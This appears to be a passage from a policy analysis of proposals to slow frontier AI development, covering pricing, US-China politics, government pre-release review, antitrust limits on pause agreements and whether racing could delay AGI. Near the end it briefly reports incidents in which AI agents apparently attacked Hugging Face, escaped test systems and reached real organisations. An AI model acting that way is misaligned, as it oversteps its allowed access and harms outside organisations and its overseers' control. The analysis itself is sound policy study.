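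Developers can therefore compete on price while holding back their most advanced models. Slower progress at the frontier might strengthen price competition. If the leaders' public models stopped improving for three months while the followers kept their pace, open-weight models would roughly catch up, and the leaders would lose much of their ability to charge more. This gives the leaders a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want any slowdown to include the followers.

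The two aims still conflict in practice. Work that makes models cheaper to run also speeds up research. Cheaper models could also increase the danger Amodei describes, which depends on the number of agents as well as their ability. If each agent costs 40 per cent less to run, the same budget pays for 67 per cent more of them. A price war also leaves less profit to pay for safety work.

The September releases and other models that came out in the autumn are weak evidence about whether the companies slowed down, since most of their training probably took place before Amodei wrote his essay. The effect of a slowdown in training would appear months later, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary research difficulties.

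### Objections to slowing down

Many American officials fear that a slowdown would let China catch up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to be accountable for what they build but also stressed staying ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another article in the state-run Global Times, relays both remarks from Reuters. After meeting President Xi, President Trump said that the United States was leading China by a lot and so was not going to be "putting on brakes".

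The public American lead is about three months, so a long one-sided pause could erase it. A short pause would give up less of that lead, and followers that learn from the leaders' models would also have less to copy. Amodei accepts much of the officials' concern. He wants to keep the controls on chip exports and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, and he has called the possibility that China would not slow down his "toughest dilemma".

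In December, senior Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown in AI development. Gao Wen, a member of China's strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He wanted to restrict only systems that might go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Both favoured cooperation on safety, and Gong called for compulsory incident reporting (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post).

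The case for American restraint is strongest if restraint makes Chinese developers less likely to race. These advisers do not make China's decisions, but their remarks give little sign that it would. The remarks suggest that an agreement to report incidents is more realistic than one to limit the pace of AI development. Trump and Xi had already agreed in September to share information about AI dangers.

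Critics also argue that the leaders want to protect their position. Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the writings of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to giving that much power to the head of the company currently winning. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

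Chinese commentators made the same accusation in Global Times. They noted that Anthropic was buying huge amounts of computing power and preparing to go public, and that small companies would struggle to pay for the extra tests and audits. One predicted that no company would slow down. Chinese state media have a clear interest in this argument, because Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on China. The point about costs is still reasonable. A $50 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of a company's annual revenue if it earns $50 billion, but half if it earns $100 million. Exempting small developers would reduce this problem, but not for those with very capable models.

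A slowdown could be necessary even if it benefits the leading developers, so their motives do not determine whether it is a good idea. It is more useful to ask whether they accept disadvantages that their rivals do not. Anthropic's six-week delay is one such disadvantage, and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was another. Both are small compared with the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei thinks would help.

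### How governments change the contest

The American government influences when companies release their models. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

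A waiting period that applies equally to the three American leaders would not necessarily change their order. But if each American model came out 30 days later, a Chinese open-weight model that would have been 93 days behind would be only 63 days behind. Chinese developers would lose some of that gain, because they cannot distil a model before its release.

Unequal treatment matters more. Anthropic's customers could not use its two best models for 19 days, long enough for some to try a competitor. Developers therefore have a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, which may or may not make their models safer. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has threatened export controls if developers don't cooperate with the government, according to a headline on the page for The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

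Limits on Chinese models would affect prices more directly. The chairs of the House committees that investigated these models recommended in November that the government keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That would cover only part of the market, but a general ban would remove many of the cheap alternatives that limit what closed developers can charge. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed such restrictions, according to Global Times. American open models like Amazon's Ergo could replace some of the lost competition, but the best Chinese open models are still ahead.

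Export controls on chips may help the United States slow its own AI development without losing its lead. But they give Chinese officials a reason to see American talk of safety as a way to hold China back, which makes a joint agreement harder to reach.

### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

American competition law could prohibit the joint action that Amodei proposes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to stop developing models could be among those condemned automatically.

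Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause development of similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Form of the scheme | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
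| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies promise each other to pause | High, because a court could condemn the agreement automatically |

Companies need firm promises, inspections and penalties before they can trust each other to pause, but a court would treat those measures as evidence of an agreement, which makes an effective pause legally dangerous.

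The companies also could not rely on safety as a defence. In 1978 engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders.

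On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They say this harms paying subscribers, and they want three times their losses and a court order ending the alleged agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

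The consumers' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that the companies made an agreement in public and knew it was legally risky. But American courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as an agreement, and talks about safety are not necessarily a promise to slow down. OpenAI's pauses are much easier to defend because it appears to have decided on them alone.

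AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, sees less need for an exemption. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

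A law that required every developer to stop at certain thresholds would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. A cautious company would also not have to trust its rivals to stop. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but Felstead thought in June that no such law was close. Clearer guidance from the competition authorities would be easier to get and would help with narrower cooperation, such as sharing test results.

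OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. It also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could consistently want both if they agreed on the limits and competed within them. Competition law is meant to allow such competition, but it makes agreeing on limits difficult.

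### How a race could delay AGI

A race could delay AGI if faster development causes more incidents and those incidents lead to pauses and restrictions. The link between incidents and such measures is well documented. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to stop some of its training, move work to more secure systems and pay for more monitoring. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* predicts higher costs and longer release cycles.

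By a rough calculation, pauses and monitoring could cancel the benefit of racing. Suppose racing makes a company's research 10 per cent faster but causes incidents like OpenAI's in 2026. If the pauses stopped all its research for 25 days, it would have 11.2 months left in the year. If monitoring also slowed its work by 8 per cent, it would make about 11.3 months of progress at the original pace (11.2 × 1.10 × 0.92), less than the 12 months it would have made without racing. OpenAI's real losses were smaller than these, but a more harmful incident could stop work for much longer.

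Nobody has shown that competition caused the attack on Hugging Face or the escape in September. A developer without rivals could also have underestimated what its agents would do. Competition may have left less time to secure the test systems, but the stated causes do not include time pressure.

Gong offered aviation as an example of strict safety rules alongside steady innovation. It also provides a clearer case of the whole sequence, from competitive pressure to accidents to delay. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to match a new Airbus model. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and American regulators grounded the type for 20 months, far longer than any time Boeing could have saved by hurrying.

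But Airbus aircraft kept flying throughout. Similarly, if a government stopped only the AI company responsible for an incident, its rivals would carry on and might reach AGI almost as soon. A disaster would substantially delay AGI only if restrictions covered all developers near the frontier, including those in China, or if the unrestricted ones stopped voluntarily. Trump's refusal to slow down and the Chinese advisers' remarks make a joint halt unlikely after small incidents, though a much larger incident could change their minds.
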